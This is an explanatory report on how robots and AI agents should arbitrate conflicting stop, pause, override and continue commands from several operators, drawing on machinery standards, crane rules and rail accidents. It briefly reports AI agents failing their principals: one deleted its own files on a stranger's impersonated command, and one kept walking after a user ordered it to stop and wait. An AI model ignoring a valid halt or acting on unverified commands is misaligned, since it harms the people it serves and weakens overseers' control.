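# How an agent should resolve conflicting interrupt commands from several operators

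## What interrupt commands are and when they conflict

An interrupt command is an instruction that changes what a robot or software agent is doing before it finishes. Pressing the red button on a conveyor is one, and so is typing "wait, not that folder" to an AI agent that is tidying a disk. Many robots and agents take commands from several people. A warehouse robot, for example, may take them from nearby workers, a shift supervisor and a remote control room. If two of these people give contradictory commands at about the same time, the robot can obey at most one of them, so someone must have decided beforehand which one it should obey.

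AI law offers little guidance so far. The EU's AI Act requires that a human overseer can interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", but Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the Act does not specify who may order the halt. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specifies how to coordinate an interruption or when operation may resume.

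### Operators, commands and arbiters

An *operator* is a person or system entitled to give an agent at least one kind of interrupt command. Some operators can give only certain kinds. For example, VDA 5050 is an interface through which fleet-control software directs mobile robots. Under version 3.0.0, which the German automotive association VDA dates to March 2026, only fleet control can cancel a robot's order, but many robots also have a hardware button that pauses them on the spot. Someone who isn't entitled to give any interrupt command is not an operator. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had impersonated its owner only by changing a display name. The agent failed to check the stranger's identity, which a rule for choosing between operators would not have fixed.

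A *halt* is a command to end the current activity and go to a safe state, one in which the agent can remain without causing or worsening harm. A wheeled robot can usually do this by standing still, but an aircraft in flight cannot. A *pause* suspends the activity so that a *resume* command can later continue it from the same point. An *override* replaces the current action with a different one. The *arbiter* is the component, inside the agent or outside it, that decides which command takes effect.

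An agent that is already acting doesn't need a command to *continue*. The command matters only when another operator has ordered a stop, and then it amounts to an objection to the stop.

A halt and an override can make a robot move differently. *VITA-E* (2025) describes a robot with two AI models, one acting while the other stands by for new input. When a user orders an emergency stop, the standby model breaks the acting model's loop and sends the robot a final command to stop moving. When the user switches it to another task, the robot first runs its stored movements backwards until it reaches its initial pose. An override can therefore begin with more motion, which someone who has just ordered a halt does not want.

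### The pinned worker and the half-finished migration

Suppose a warehouse robot has pinned Ana, a floor worker, against a rack. Ana orders it to reverse. Ben, the supervisor, sees from 20 metres away that something has gone wrong and orders a halt. Chi, who controls the fleet remotely, sees only that the robot has stopped making progress and orders it to continue. All three are operators, and each command is reasonable given what its sender can see.

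In the software counterpart, an AI agent is migrating a company's customer records from an old database layout to a new one. It has copied about half of them when three staff members write to it.

| Warehouse operator | Rank (3 is highest) | Position | Command | Counterpart in the migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, floor worker | 1 | Beside the robot | Reverse (an override) | An engineer whose application has begun to fail: undo the changes |
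| Ben, supervisor | 2 | 20 metres away | Halt | The team lead: halt |
| Chi, fleet controller | 3 | Remote | Continue | The head of operations: continue |

Ana is freed only if the robot reverses. If it freezes in place, which is what Ben has in mind, she stays trapped, so standstill is not a safe state here. Halting the agent during the migration has a similar problem. Perez notes that a halted system leaves behind tasks it has already scheduled and instructions it has already sent. If the agent has queued a job to delete the old records at midnight, halting the agent at eleven does not stop the deletion.

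### What people mean by "stop"

Ben will probably just shout "stop", which doesn't identify which command he means. *Making Sense of Stop* (2021) examined how people use the word with robots. Its recordings came from an experiment in which participants spoke to a robot they believed was autonomous as it searched a distant building. In fact, one experimenter interpreted their speech and typed the replies, and another drove the robot with a joystick.

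*Multifloor Dialogue Structure* (Traum, 2022) lists four meanings of "stop": halting motion; pausing, as at a stop sign; cancelling the current action, which need not involve movement; and cancelling a future action, as in "don't do that again". In this report, ending a motion or an action is a halt, and waiting is a pause. A ban on future actions reaches beyond the current activity.

Across 208 trials of twenty minutes each, *Making Sense of Stop* sorted 132 uses by when they occurred:

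- 71 came while the robot was carrying out an instruction. In 59 of these the operator apparently just wanted it to stop moving, often to look at something new. In the other 12 "stop" opened a correction, so the operator wanted the instruction changed or replaced.
- 38 were part of the original instruction, as in "stop at wall". Many of these asked for nothing extra, since the robot would have stopped there anyway.
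- 14 came after the robot had already finished.
- The remaining 9 came while operator and robot were still clarifying the instruction.

These counts are rough, because the analysts had to infer intent from what the operator said next. Each robot also had only one operator, so the study includes no disagreements between people. But it does show that an arbiter cannot tell which command is meant from the word alone, even when only one person is speaking. The paper lists seven things a robot might reasonably do on hearing "stop", including braking, pausing, asking for clarification and ignoring the command as redundant.

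When two operators give the same command, its ambiguity can hide a conflict. Suppose Ben and Chi both tell a robot to "stop", but Ben means "abandon this job" and Chi means "wait until the aisle is clear". They seem to agree until the aisle clears and the robot has to either resume the job or abandon it.

### Which commands really conflict

Two commands conflict if the agent cannot carry out both, as when Ben tells it to halt and Chi tells it to continue. Under VDA 5050, which command prevails can depend on how the installation is configured. In some installations, a remote resume command can restart a robot that someone has paused with the button on its body. In others, a hardware switch can override the remote command, which then fails.

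When one operator commands a halt and another a pause, both want the robot to stop now and disagree only about what happens to its job. Under VDA's interface, a paused robot keeps its order and resumes it on command. If fleet control cancels the order, the robot reports its scheduled actions as failed, goes idle and needs a new order. An arbiter can therefore stop the robot at once and then decide, while it is stationary, whether to keep or cancel the order.

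Incompatible overrides have no first step in common, as when Ana orders the robot to reverse and a colleague orders it to turn left. The interface prohibits a similar kind of conflict. A command for immediate execution must not conflict with the robot's current order, for instance by lowering the fork when the order is to raise it. This rule makes the sender responsible for avoiding the conflict, but it doesn't cover how to choose between two senders who each believe they are right.

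Some commands seem contradictory but are compatible because they concern different things. "Stop driving" from Ben and "keep the warning light on" from Chi can both take effect. VDA 5050 makes this checkable by labeling each action with whether the robot may drive while the action runs and whether other actions may run alongside it. In the migration, "stop copying" and "keep the backup running" are also compatible, so an arbiter has no reason to discard either.

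The same point applies to whole fleets. *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (2026) describes an arbiter that leases each robot to one operator at a time. A leased robot appears red to the other operators, who cannot take active control of it until it turns white. Because each lease covers one robot and not the whole workspace, two people can direct two robots without interfering with each other. This seems a good design for ordinary driving. But if a lease also covered halts, Ben could not stop a warehouse robot leased to Chi, and the software would show no conflict even though the two still disagreed about what the robot should do.

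### The conflict window

The *conflict window* is the period in which a second command can still change how the agent responds to the first. A robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 1.5 seconds and a little over 1.1 metres to stop. If Ben orders it to halt and Chi orders it to continue one second later, the robot is still moving at 0.5 metres per second and will speed up again if the arbiter prefers Chi's command. Chi's command falls within the conflict window, so the two commands conflict as fully as if they had arrived at the same time.

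Conversely, two commands given milliseconds apart may not conflict. If a database agent needs five milliseconds to make a deletion permanent, a halt that arrives ten milliseconds after the order to delete is too late to prevent it. "Simultaneous" therefore has to mean "within the conflict window". A rule limited to commands given at the same instant would almost never apply, and clock error and message delay would make it hard to tell when it did.

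Operators often can't tell whether an action can still be interrupted. In one exchange in *Making Sense of Stop*, the operator sent the robot forward ten feet and then said "stop". The experimenter at the joystick had already reported the movement as done, but the operator had not yet received the report. Similarly, under VDA 5050, a cancellation that reaches an idle robot fails with a warning that there is no order to cancel.

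The length of the window depends on both the pair of commands and the machine. A robot that follows fixed lines may respond to a cancellation by driving on to the next stopping point, and it must also finish any action it cannot interrupt. During that time, operators cannot revive the order, because the robot must not accept updates to an order that fleet control has cancelled. A pause might still have an effect, since it does not require the robot to reach the next stopping point. After the window closes, a contrary command is a request to restart a stopped agent, and the case for granting it may be quite different.

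### Missed stops and needless stops

An arbiter can cause a *missed stop*, in which the agent carries on when it should have stopped, or a *needless stop*, in which it stops when it should have carried on. Perez finds both errors in the use of escalator stop buttons. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. But a needless emergency stop can make riders fall. For that reason Washington's transit authority long avoided publicising its escalator buttons, until clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider and the authority ordered prominent signs. Measures that make stopping easier tend to reduce missed stops but increase needless ones.

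At Davis station nobody gave the command, but an agent can also miss a stop that somebody has clearly ordered. In a demonstration in *HODAgent* (2026), a user told a humanoid robot to stop immediately, cancel its current movement and not continue until asked. The HODAgent system stopped, waited, kept the destination as an unfinished task and resumed on request. A comparison agent built on ReAct, a common pattern in which a language model alternates between reasoning and acting, kept walking and arrived before the user had asked it to go on. This was a single episode with one user and no conflicting commands. When operators conflict, an agent can also fail to stop because the arbiter receives a valid halt but sets it aside in favour of somebody else's command.

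It is hard to say which error is more common. Perez had two language models independently code some 1,400 incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nothing stopped the system. But some of those systems may have been impossible to stop in time, and a database of harms will contain few of the needless stops that only wasted a few hours.

### Four rules and their winners

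Designers have four basic rules to choose from, and in the warehouse they disagree:

- Under the *most-conservative-wins rule*, the command that permits the least activity takes effect, whoever gave it. Ben wins and the robot halts, with Ana still pinned.
- Under the *rank rule*, the command of the operator with the highest authority takes effect. Chi wins and the robot pushes on.
- Under the *proximity rule*, the command of the operator nearest to the agent or the hazard takes effect. Ana wins and the robot backs away.
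- Under the *recency rule*, the latest command takes effect. If the commands arrive in the order Ana, Ben, Chi, then Chi wins; if Ben's arrives last, the robot halts.

The conservative, rank and recency rules give the same results in the migration case. The proximity rule needs some interpretation there, because physical distance from a database isn't relevant. The engineer counts as nearest only if "near" means closest to the damage, and the agent would have to know whose application was failing to apply the rule.

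## Letting the most conservative command win

Under the most-conservative-wins rule, Ben's halt takes effect even though Chi outranks Ben and Ana is closer to the robot. Machinery designers already follow this rule, so anyone who presses the emergency stop button on a production line stops the line, whatever the person at the main controls would prefer.

### Stop buttons and crane signals

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), is the reference standard for the red emergency-stop button. Clause 4.1.1 requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must work at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, but it must not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, and no start command may affect the stopped operations before then. If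 Ben pressed such a button, Chi's orders to continue would have no effect until someone reset the stop.

The same clause requires designers to build the function so that nobody has to consider the consequences before using it. A worker who sees a sleeve going into a roller should not have to wonder whether stopping will ruin the batch or jam the next machine. The designer must deal with that beforehand, for instance by choosing how sharply the machine brakes and in what order its parts shut down. The standard doesn't apply to hand-held machines, or to machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. ISO is reviewing the 2015 text but still lists it as the current edition.

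Similar rules are law in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), on machinery, gives stop controls priority over start controls and requires a stop control at every workstation (Annex III, section 1.2.4.1). Where a machine has several control positions, section 1.2.2 requires that using one blocks the others, "except for stop controls and emergency stops". For example, if Ben is running a long press from a panel at its left end, Chi cannot start or redirect it from the panel at the right end but can still stop it.

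Section 1.2.1 also requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. An arbiter would violate this rule if, during the conflict window, it let Chi's "continue" override Ben's stop command while the robot was still braking.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. Some copies give 14 January, which the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* corrected. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 made the regulation, rather than the AI Act, the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the regulation. A warehouse robot therefore comes under fairly specific rules on stopping,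 even though the AI Act leaves open who may order a halt. The agent migrating customer records is not a machine, so its owner would have to choose to adopt the most-conservative-wins rule.

Crane work follows a version of this rule. The driver often cannot see the load and relies on hand or radio signals from someone who can. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, allows only one person at a time to signal a crane (29 CFR 1926.1419(h)), except when the signal is to stop. Under paragraph (j), anyone who becomes aware of a safety problem must give the stop or emergency stop signal, so a labourer who notices a frayed sling must interrupt the lift. Section 1926.1417(y) requires the driver to obey a stop signal "irrespective of who gives it". The driver must also stop safely on losing contact with the signaller, and can resume only after a proper signal.

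These rules come from different places and cover different equipment, but they all let only one control position or signaller direct the machine at a time, while letting anybody in a position to see trouble stop it. The robot leases described earlier fit this pattern as long as they never block another operator's halt.

The division has a practical reason: the person who sees the danger is often not the person in charge, and asking permission takes time. It also has a logical reason, which can be shown with a little set theory.

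### The rule as an intersection of sets

Suppose the warehouse robot's next action can be to push forward, reverse or stand still. Each command permits a set of these actions, and every set includes standing still.

- Ana's order to reverse: {reverse, stand still}
- Ben's halt: {stand still}
- Chi's order to continue: {push forward, stand still}

The arbiter allows only the actions that appear in every set, i.e. their intersection (P ∩ Q for two sets P and Q). If an operator ordered one of these actions, the robot performs it. Otherwise the robot stands still.

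| Who has given a command | Actions in every set | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Ana only | Reverse, stand still | Reverses |
| Chi only | Push forward, stand still | Pushes forward |
| Ana and Ben | Stand still | Stands still |
| Ben and Chi | Stand still | Stands still |
| Ana and Chi | Stand still | Stands still |
| All three | Stand still | Stands still |

In the row for Ana and Chi, the robot stands still even though neither of them wants it to and Ben hasn't spoken. "The most conservative command wins" is therefore a slightly loose description. When one set lies inside another, as Ben's lies inside Chi's, the smaller set is the intersection, and one command does win outright. When neither set contains the other, the robot may do something nobody asked for. The same happens with the migration. The engineer permits undoing, the head of operations permits copying, and the only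 thing both permit is making no further changes, so the database stays half migrated.

An intersection can also leave the robot able to keep working. Suppose Ben limits the robot to 0.5 metres per second and Chi tells it to keep out of aisle 4. The robot can satisfy both by driving slowly through the other aisles. If Ana then sets a limit of 0.3 metres per second, the lower limit applies and the robot carries on working. If designers offer only a halt button, operators can't restrict the robot without stopping it, because a halt command permits only standstill and so does any intersection that includes it.

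### Why arrival order stops mattering

Three properties of intersection make the rule easy to implement.

- It is *commutative*: P ∩ Q = Q ∩ P. An action that belongs to both sets does so whichever set the arbiter looks at first, so the order in which two commands arrive does not affect the result.
- It is *associative*: (P ∩ Q) ∩ R = P ∩ (Q ∩ R). Each side contains exactly the actions found in all three sets. One component can combine Ana's command with Ben's and pass the result to another component that has heard only from Chi.
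- It is *idempotent*: P ∩ P = P. If Ben's radio sends the same halt five times because the connection is poor, the effect is the same as sending it once.

The outcome therefore depends only on which commands are in force. Ana, Ben and Chi can speak in six orders, and the robot ends up standing still in all of them. Under the recency rule, each operator would win in two of the six.

With this rule, the order of commands doesn't affect the result, so the arbiter needs neither synchronised clocks nor a tie-break for simultaneous commands. If Chi orders the robot to continue while it is still braking on Ben's halt, the intersection of {stand still} and {push forward, stand still} is {stand still}, so the robot keeps braking. The result would be the same if Chi had spoken first.

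Delay still matters. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels an extra 75 centimetres if Ben's halt reaches it half a second late, and no rule for combining commands can recover that distance. The derivation also assumes that commands stay in force once given. If Ben can withdraw a halt, it matters again whether his withdrawal came before or after somebody else's.

The algebra also explains why machinery law lets many people stop a machine but only one person direct it. A stop command only removes actions, so any number of people can give one and their commands will always combine into something the machine can carry out. An order to move achieves its purpose only if everyone else's commands still allow that particular action. If six people could direct a crane under this rule, their conflicting signals would keep it motionless for much of the day. When only one person can direct the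 machine, the arbiter rarely has to combine two orders to move.

This rule also improves security, because adding a command can shrink the set of permitted actions but never enlarge it. Someone who steals a stop-only account can halt the robot, which may itself cause harm, but cannot drive it into anyone.

### What standing still in every set assumes

Including standstill in every command's set of permitted actions guarantees that the arbiter always has at least one action available. Otherwise, if Ana's order permitted only reversing and a colleague's permitted only turning left, the intersection of their sets would be empty.

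But Ana needs the robot to reverse, and this rule treats Ana's order, like every other, as mere permission. An intersection of permissions can't express an obligation to move, so Ana stays pinned. As the table shows, this would happen even without Ben's halt, because Chi's "continue" is enough to cancel the reversal.

Machinery rules give designers some room to use responses other than standstill. ISO protects the release of trapped people and notes that an emergency stop can also trigger other functions, including a reversal of motion, where that would reduce the harm. The European Union likewise requires emergency stop devices to trigger certain safeguard movements, or let someone trigger them, where necessary. In the algebra, a designer can replace standstill with another safe state in every set and all three properties will still hold, but the algebra doesn't determine which state is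 safe.

### When both operators want a stop

Two operators may agree that a machine should stop but disagree about how abruptly. A motion controller manual on ManualsLib describes a fixed order of priority for three kinds of stop, in which a higher number overrides a lower one. Process 1 is an ordinary stop with deceleration, Process 2 is a rapid stop, and Process 3 is an immediate stop with no controlled deceleration. If a cause for a rapid stop arises while the machine is slowing gently, the controller switches to the rapid stop, even if the gentle deceleration was just the normal end of a movement.

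Taking the highest number is the same rule as intersection, so it is also commutative, associative and idempotent. Suppose a gentle stop means "come to rest within 1.2 metres" and a hard stop means "come to rest within 0.4 metres". Every motion that meets the second condition also meets the first, so the hard stop's set lies inside the gentle stop's, and their intersection is the hard stop's set.

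Suppose the robot is travelling at 1.5 metres per second, and brakes at 1 metre per second squared in a gentle stop and at 3 in a hard one. A gentle stop takes about 1.13 metres and a hard stop about 0.38. If Ben orders a gentle stop and Ana orders a hard one half a second later, the robot has covered 0.63 metres and slowed to 1 metre per second when it starts braking hard, and it stops after about 0.79 metres in total. If Ana's command comes first, Ben's gentler one changes nothing and the robot stops in about 0.38 metres.

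Choosing the harder stop is conservative only if it is also safer, and on an escalator it may not be. Perez describes the "glide stop", which brings an escalator to rest over as much as 60 inches (about 1.5 metres) so that it doesn't pitch riders forward. Operators use it for ordinary halts and keep the abrupt stop for emergencies. A designer who ranks stops by severity assumes that each one is safer than the one below it, and that assumption needs checking for each machine.

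### Giving everyone a veto

The obvious objection to this rule is that anyone can block the work, since one halt overrides a hundred orders to continue. A prankster, a nervous trainee or an employee with a grudge can stop the warehouse, because the arbiter doesn't check whether a halt is justified.

If the arbiter gives halts a very large weight, they will nearly always prevail, but a sufficiently valuable job can still outweigh a dubious halt, so the stop is not guaranteed. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of utility cannot express the rule that disobeying a shutdown command is never permissible, because the penalty for disobedience would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for finishing the task. A designer who wants that guarantee has to rank the stop above every other objective, as ISO 13850 does by having the emergency stop override all other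 functions. This ranking also gives a veto to any operator who can issue a stop.

Transport operators mostly let anyone press the emergency stop button and punish misuse afterwards. Under London's railway byelaws, people can be fined for stopping an escalator when there is no emergency, or for activating any emergency system "without reasonable cause". A rider whose shoelace is caught in the steps can press the button without asking permission, and the "reasonable cause" wording should protect someone who presses it in an honest mistake.

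But fines come too late for a rider who has already fallen, and it can be impossible to find out who pressed a button that everybody could reach. Perez cites a 1997 Maryland case, *Holzhauer v. Saks & Co.*, in which the court refused to presume from the accident itself that the store running the escalator had been negligent. If nobody can identify the person who pressed the button either, the injured rider may have no one to hold responsible.

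Software should do better on this point, since an agent can log which account sent each halt, but it does worse at limiting halts to people with a reason to send them. The people who can reach a button on a factory floor are mostly people the machine could hurt, so being there is a rough test of whether they have a reason to press it. Network access provides no such test. The agent described earlier, which shut itself down for a stranger using its owner's display name, in effect let anyone on the internet stop it. For a remotely controlled agent, "open" should probably mean open to every operator whose identity the system has checked. A robot can also have a physical button for anyone standing next to it.

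Severe penalties could also discourage people from pressing the button when they should. After the death at Davis station, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign urging riders to use the emergency buttons. In July 2026 the same escalator trapped another rider, and Perez reports that someone used the stop within about two minutes, instead of more than twenty. Two accidents can't show that the campaign made the difference, especially since the first happened shortly before five in the morning. But the problem in the first accident was hesitation, which the threat of a fine is unlikely to reduce.

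### How many false alarms are worth it

The stronger reply to the objection is about costs. Let p be the probability that a given halt is justified, M the cost of a missed stop and N the cost of a needless one. Assume that obeying a justified halt prevents the harm. Ignoring the halt then has an expected cost of p × M, and obeying it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × N. Obeying is cheaper whenever

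p > N / (M + N).

If a missed stop does a thousand times as much harm as a needless one, the agent should obey a halt whenever the chance that it is justified exceeds 1 in 1,001. Suppose only one halt in a hundred is justified, a rate of false alarms most supervisors would find intolerable. If a needless stop does one unit of harm, ignoring a halt would still do ten units on average, and obeying it would do just under one. An arbiter that demanded reasons first would have to judge them extremely well to improve on this, and the time it spent judging would cause missed stops.

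The figures are only illustrative, and they treat each halt in isolation. If someone halts the robot every five minutes out of spite, fewer than 1 in 1,001 of those halts may be justified, and the inequality then favors ignoring them. The sensible remedy is to revoke that person's permission to halt the robot. Having the arbiter question halts while the robot is moving would be much riskier, because it would also question everyone else's.

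Designers can also limit the disruption from a needless stop without restricting who may order one. Under ISO's standard, each emergency stop device has a *span of control*, a section of the machinery fixed in advance, so a prank at the packing station need not stop the loading dock. The span can't be too narrow, because the European Union requires stop controls to stop related equipment as well if its continued operation may be dangerous. Simple physical measures can reduce accidental stops. For example, ISO describes a shroud that makes a button harder to knock by mistake but doesn't block anyone who means to press it.

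The cost argument depends on N being small compared with M. If a missed stop is only twice as bad as a needless one, the threshold rises to one in three, and it becomes reasonable to consider who gave the command. Process plants are the standard example, because shutting one down abruptly can release hazardous material. Perez notes that US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". California modified this for refineries after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant. Refinery employers in the state must give every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

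## When halting is itself dangerous

Refineries limit who may order a shutdown because cutting the power or closing a valve may upset the balance of heat, pressure and reactive chemicals in a running plant, setting off a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas. Stopping in place may also be wrong for a train in a tunnel or a robot pressing someone against a rack. The most-conservative-wins rule, as described so far, always permits stopping, so it needs a better definition of a halt.

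### Plants, aircraft and trains

Engineers decide in advance the order in which a process plant shuts down. In the usual arrangement, as Perez describes it, sensors measure conditions such as pressure, and when a reading crosses a threshold, an automatic system operates the shutdown valves to bring the plant to a defined safe state. In a common design, losing power or signal also drives the plant towards that state. Even when a US federal court halts a workplace operation because of imminent danger, it must let the employer stop "in a safe and orderly manner".

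European machinery law makes a similar allowance. According to the European Commission's guide to the Machinery Directive, where parts of a machine must stop in a given order, the control system must ignore stop signals that would break that order. For example, if a pump cools a heater, an operator's order to stop only the pump should have no effect until the heater is off. Stop controls still have priority over start controls.

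Aircraft in flight can't stop where they are. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, the order took effect immediately, but Perez notes that it let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing".

Trains can stop almost anywhere, but some places are much worse than others. On current British carriages, a passenger who pulls the alarm at a platform applies the brakes. Between stations, as Perez explains, the alarm only alerts the driver, who can stop at once or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

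This works badly if nobody tells the passengers. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, an electrical fault in a motor filled a carriage with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and couldn't open the doors, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. Perez reports that the alarm had worked as its designers intended. In 2023, around 100 people left a train at Clapham Common in much the same way. An arbiter that delays a stop for good reason should say so at once, or the person who asked for the stop may try something more dangerous.

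A train that has stopped can also endanger the one behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898 required the guard to go back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail, which warned the next driver when a wheel set them off. Crews now have quicker methods, such as clipping a wire across the rails to turn the signals behind them to danger. A robot that halts in a busy aisle needs to warn the robots behind it too.

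### Lac-Mégantic

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked an oil train on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles from the town of Lac-Mégantic. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Runaway and main-track derailment* (2014), holding the train there took about 146,700 pounds of braking force. The engineer set seven hand brakes, which need no power, but they supplied only about 48,600 pounds. The locomotives' air brakes supplied another 215,500 pounds, more than enough to hold the train, but they depended on a compressor in the lead locomotive, the only locomotive still running.

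Later that night the lead locomotive caught fire. Following the railway's instructions, firefighters shut down its engine and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab. This put out the fire but also stopped the compressor, and the air brakes began to lose pressure at about one pound per square inch per minute. After roughly an hour, the air brakes supplied only 97,400 pounds of braking force. Together with the hand brakes, that made 146,000 pounds, 700 less than was needed to hold the train. The train rolled downhill, reached 65 miles per hour and derailed near the centre of the town, killing 47 people.

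Nobody had ordered this train to move. The engineer wanted it parked and the firefighters wanted the engine off, so an arbiter that always chose the least activity would have satisfied both. But a safe state is one in which the agent can remain, and after the shutdown the train could stay in place for only about an hour. Before using standstill as a safe state, a designer has to find out what holds the machine in place and whether halting would disable it.

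The shutdown was one of many causes. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* lists 18 causes and contributing factors. Railway rules required the hand brakes to hold the train alone, but the engineer tested them with the locomotive air brakes still on, so the test couldn't show that the hand brakes were insufficient. The firefighters also had little choice but to shut down the engine, because it was on fire.

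The train lacked a brake that came on when the power went off. Its automatic brakes would have applied if the pressure had fallen by about three pounds per square inch per minute, but the leak was too slow. Many locomotives also brake when someone cuts the power to the device that checks whether the driver is alert. On this locomotive, the device drew its power directly from the battery, so opening the breakers had no effect. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded that the train would probably have stayed in place if this brake had come on. It tested eight of the railway's locomotives, and five failed to brake when investigators opened the breakers.

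Two other locomotives on the train could restart themselves when brake pressure fell, but the engineer had shut them down by hand, which disabled that function. The traffic controller knew that no locomotive was running and assumed that the hand brakes were sufficient. The employee the railway sent to meet the firefighters had no background in operating locomotives. Each knew something about the stop, but none realized both that the brakes needed a running engine and that the hand brakes were too weak to replace them.

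### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

According to a note in ISO's emergency-stop standard, some equipment, such as braking devices or magnetic chucks, may have to keep running during a stop. A magnetic chuck holds a piece of metal in place while a machine works on it. If an emergency stop cut the chuck's power while the piece was spinning, the piece could fly off.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, classifies stops by what happens to the machine's power. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives the matching definitions from NFPA 79, an American standard.

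| Stop category | Power while the machine slows | Power after it has stopped | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Off | The motors can't help to brake |
| 1 | On | Off | Nothing that needs power can hold a load |
| 2 | On | On | A control fault could restart the machine |

Category 2 stops have the drawback of leaving the power on, so European law requires the control system to monitor any stop that does this. One machine may offer several kinds of stop. On the mobile robots described in MiR's *Types of stop*, pausing leaves the moving parts connected to power, while the emergency button disconnects them immediately.

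Suppose Ben triggers a category 1 stop and Chi a category 2. Both stops brake the robot under power, so it can start braking at once. They differ only at standstill, when category 1 cuts the power and category 2 leaves it on. Cutting the power is the better default because it prevents an unexpected restart, unless the robot needs power to hold something up.

Categories 0 and 1 conflict immediately, because powered braking needs the power that category 0 removes. The robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second stops in about 0.38 metres under hard braking. If it has no other brakes and rolls to rest at 0.5 metres per second squared, cutting the power lengthens that to 2.25 metres, even though category 0 sounds like the more drastic stop. But if the robot has spring-loaded brakes that clamp when the power goes, category 0 may stop it just as quickly, and will still work if a fault in the motor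 controller makes powered braking impossible.

No single ranking of the stop categories suits every machine, so the designer should decide which category is better for each machine and connect all of that machine's emergency buttons to it. Operators then don't have to choose between categories. In ManualsLib's *1.1.3 Protective stop and emergency stop*, from a robot controller's manual, an emergency stop can be either category 0 or category 1, and the installer can change the setting.

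Category 1 also suggests how to repair the most-conservative-wins rule. A Category 1 stop lets the machine complete one short manoeuvre, braking, before the power goes off. A designer can add a timer that cuts the power anyway if the machine hasn't stopped within a set time.

### Freeing Ana

None of the three categories frees Ana. A category 2 stop may leave the motors holding the robot against her. Categories 0 and 1 help only if somebody can then push the robot away, which spring-loaded brakes would prevent. Nobody can move a MiR robot after an emergency stop until someone has released the button and pressed Restart. If Ben hit the red button to help Ana, someone would have to undo his stop before the robot could back away from her.

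ISO requires that an emergency stop not impair the release of trapped people, so the robot needs a release that still works after a halt. The simplest is a lever that frees the brakes so that Ben can push the robot by hand. In a powered version, a "halt" command given while the robot is pressing on someone would make it back away slowly along the path it came by, stop when the pressure ends, and hold its position. At 0.1 metres per second, backing away by 30 centimetres takes three seconds.

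Automatic release can also be dangerous. Someone may have stepped behind the robot, or Ana's sleeve may have caught in a wheel, so reversing could injure her further. If the robot cannot tell these situations apart, it would be better to stop and let a person start the release, which European law allows. Either way, Ana's order to reverse no longer conflicts with Ben's halt, because it specifies how to carry out the halt, and the robot overrides only Chi's "continue".

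### Halting between two writes

The migration has a similar problem. Suppose the agent moves each customer's account balance by writing it to the new database, then setting the balance in the old one to zero. If the agent freezes between the two writes for a customer with 40 euros in credit, both databases will show 40 euros, and any program that adds them together will get 80.

| Where the agent stops | Old database | New database | Total |
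|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first write | €40 | €0 | €40 |
| Between the writes | €40 | €40 | €80 |
| After finishing the second write | €0 | €40 | €40 |
| After undoing the first write | €40 | €0 | €40 |

If a halt arrives between the two writes, the agent should finish the second or roll back the first rather than freeze, since either restores the correct total. Reversing the order of the writes wouldn't help, because the customer's credit would then be briefly missing from both databases.

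The standard remedy for this in databases is the *transaction*, a group of writes that take effect together or not at all. If both balances sit in one database and the agent puts both writes in one transaction, the agent can stop at any moment, because the database discards both writes if the transaction is not completed. Halting is harder to make safe when an action spans systems that share no transaction, such as when the agent charges a card and then records the payment. Perez cites a survey of agent security that found that many deployed agents lack transactional safeguards or rollback.

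If 100,000 records remain and each takes 20 milliseconds, the agent can finish the current record within 20 milliseconds, but finishing the migration would take another 33 minutes. Undoing everything, as the engineer wants, could take just as long. When the team lead orders a halt, the agent should therefore finish only the current record and let people decide what to do about the rest. It should also cancel the midnight job that would delete the old records, because the half-finished migration isn't safe while that deletion is still scheduled.

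### A halt as a route to a safe state

The repaired rule still gives halts priority, but a halt now requires the agent to go to the nearest safe state within a time limit. It takes five steps.

1. *Divide the task into phases.* A new phase begins wherever freezing on the spot would have different consequences.
2. *Choose a safe state for each phase.* The designer also lists what must keep running to maintain it, such as a brake compressor.
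3. *Set a time limit for reaching it.* The limit runs from the first halt. If Ben repeats the command, the clock does not start again, and Chi's "continue" cannot extend it.
4. *On a halt, allow only the actions that lead to the safe state.* The agent starts no new work and tells the operators what it is doing.
5. *If time runs out, use a fallback.* A mechanism that the agent doesn't control cuts the power or closes its accounts, and alerts people to whatever remains unfinished.

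The "nearest" safe state is the one the agent can reach soonest without creating a worse danger on the way. The table applies the rule to both examples, using illustrative limits.

| Phase | If the agent simply froze | What a halt means | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot driving in a clear aisle | It would be safe | Brake and hold | 2 seconds |
| Robot pressing on a person | The person would stay pinned | Release the person, then hold | 5 seconds |
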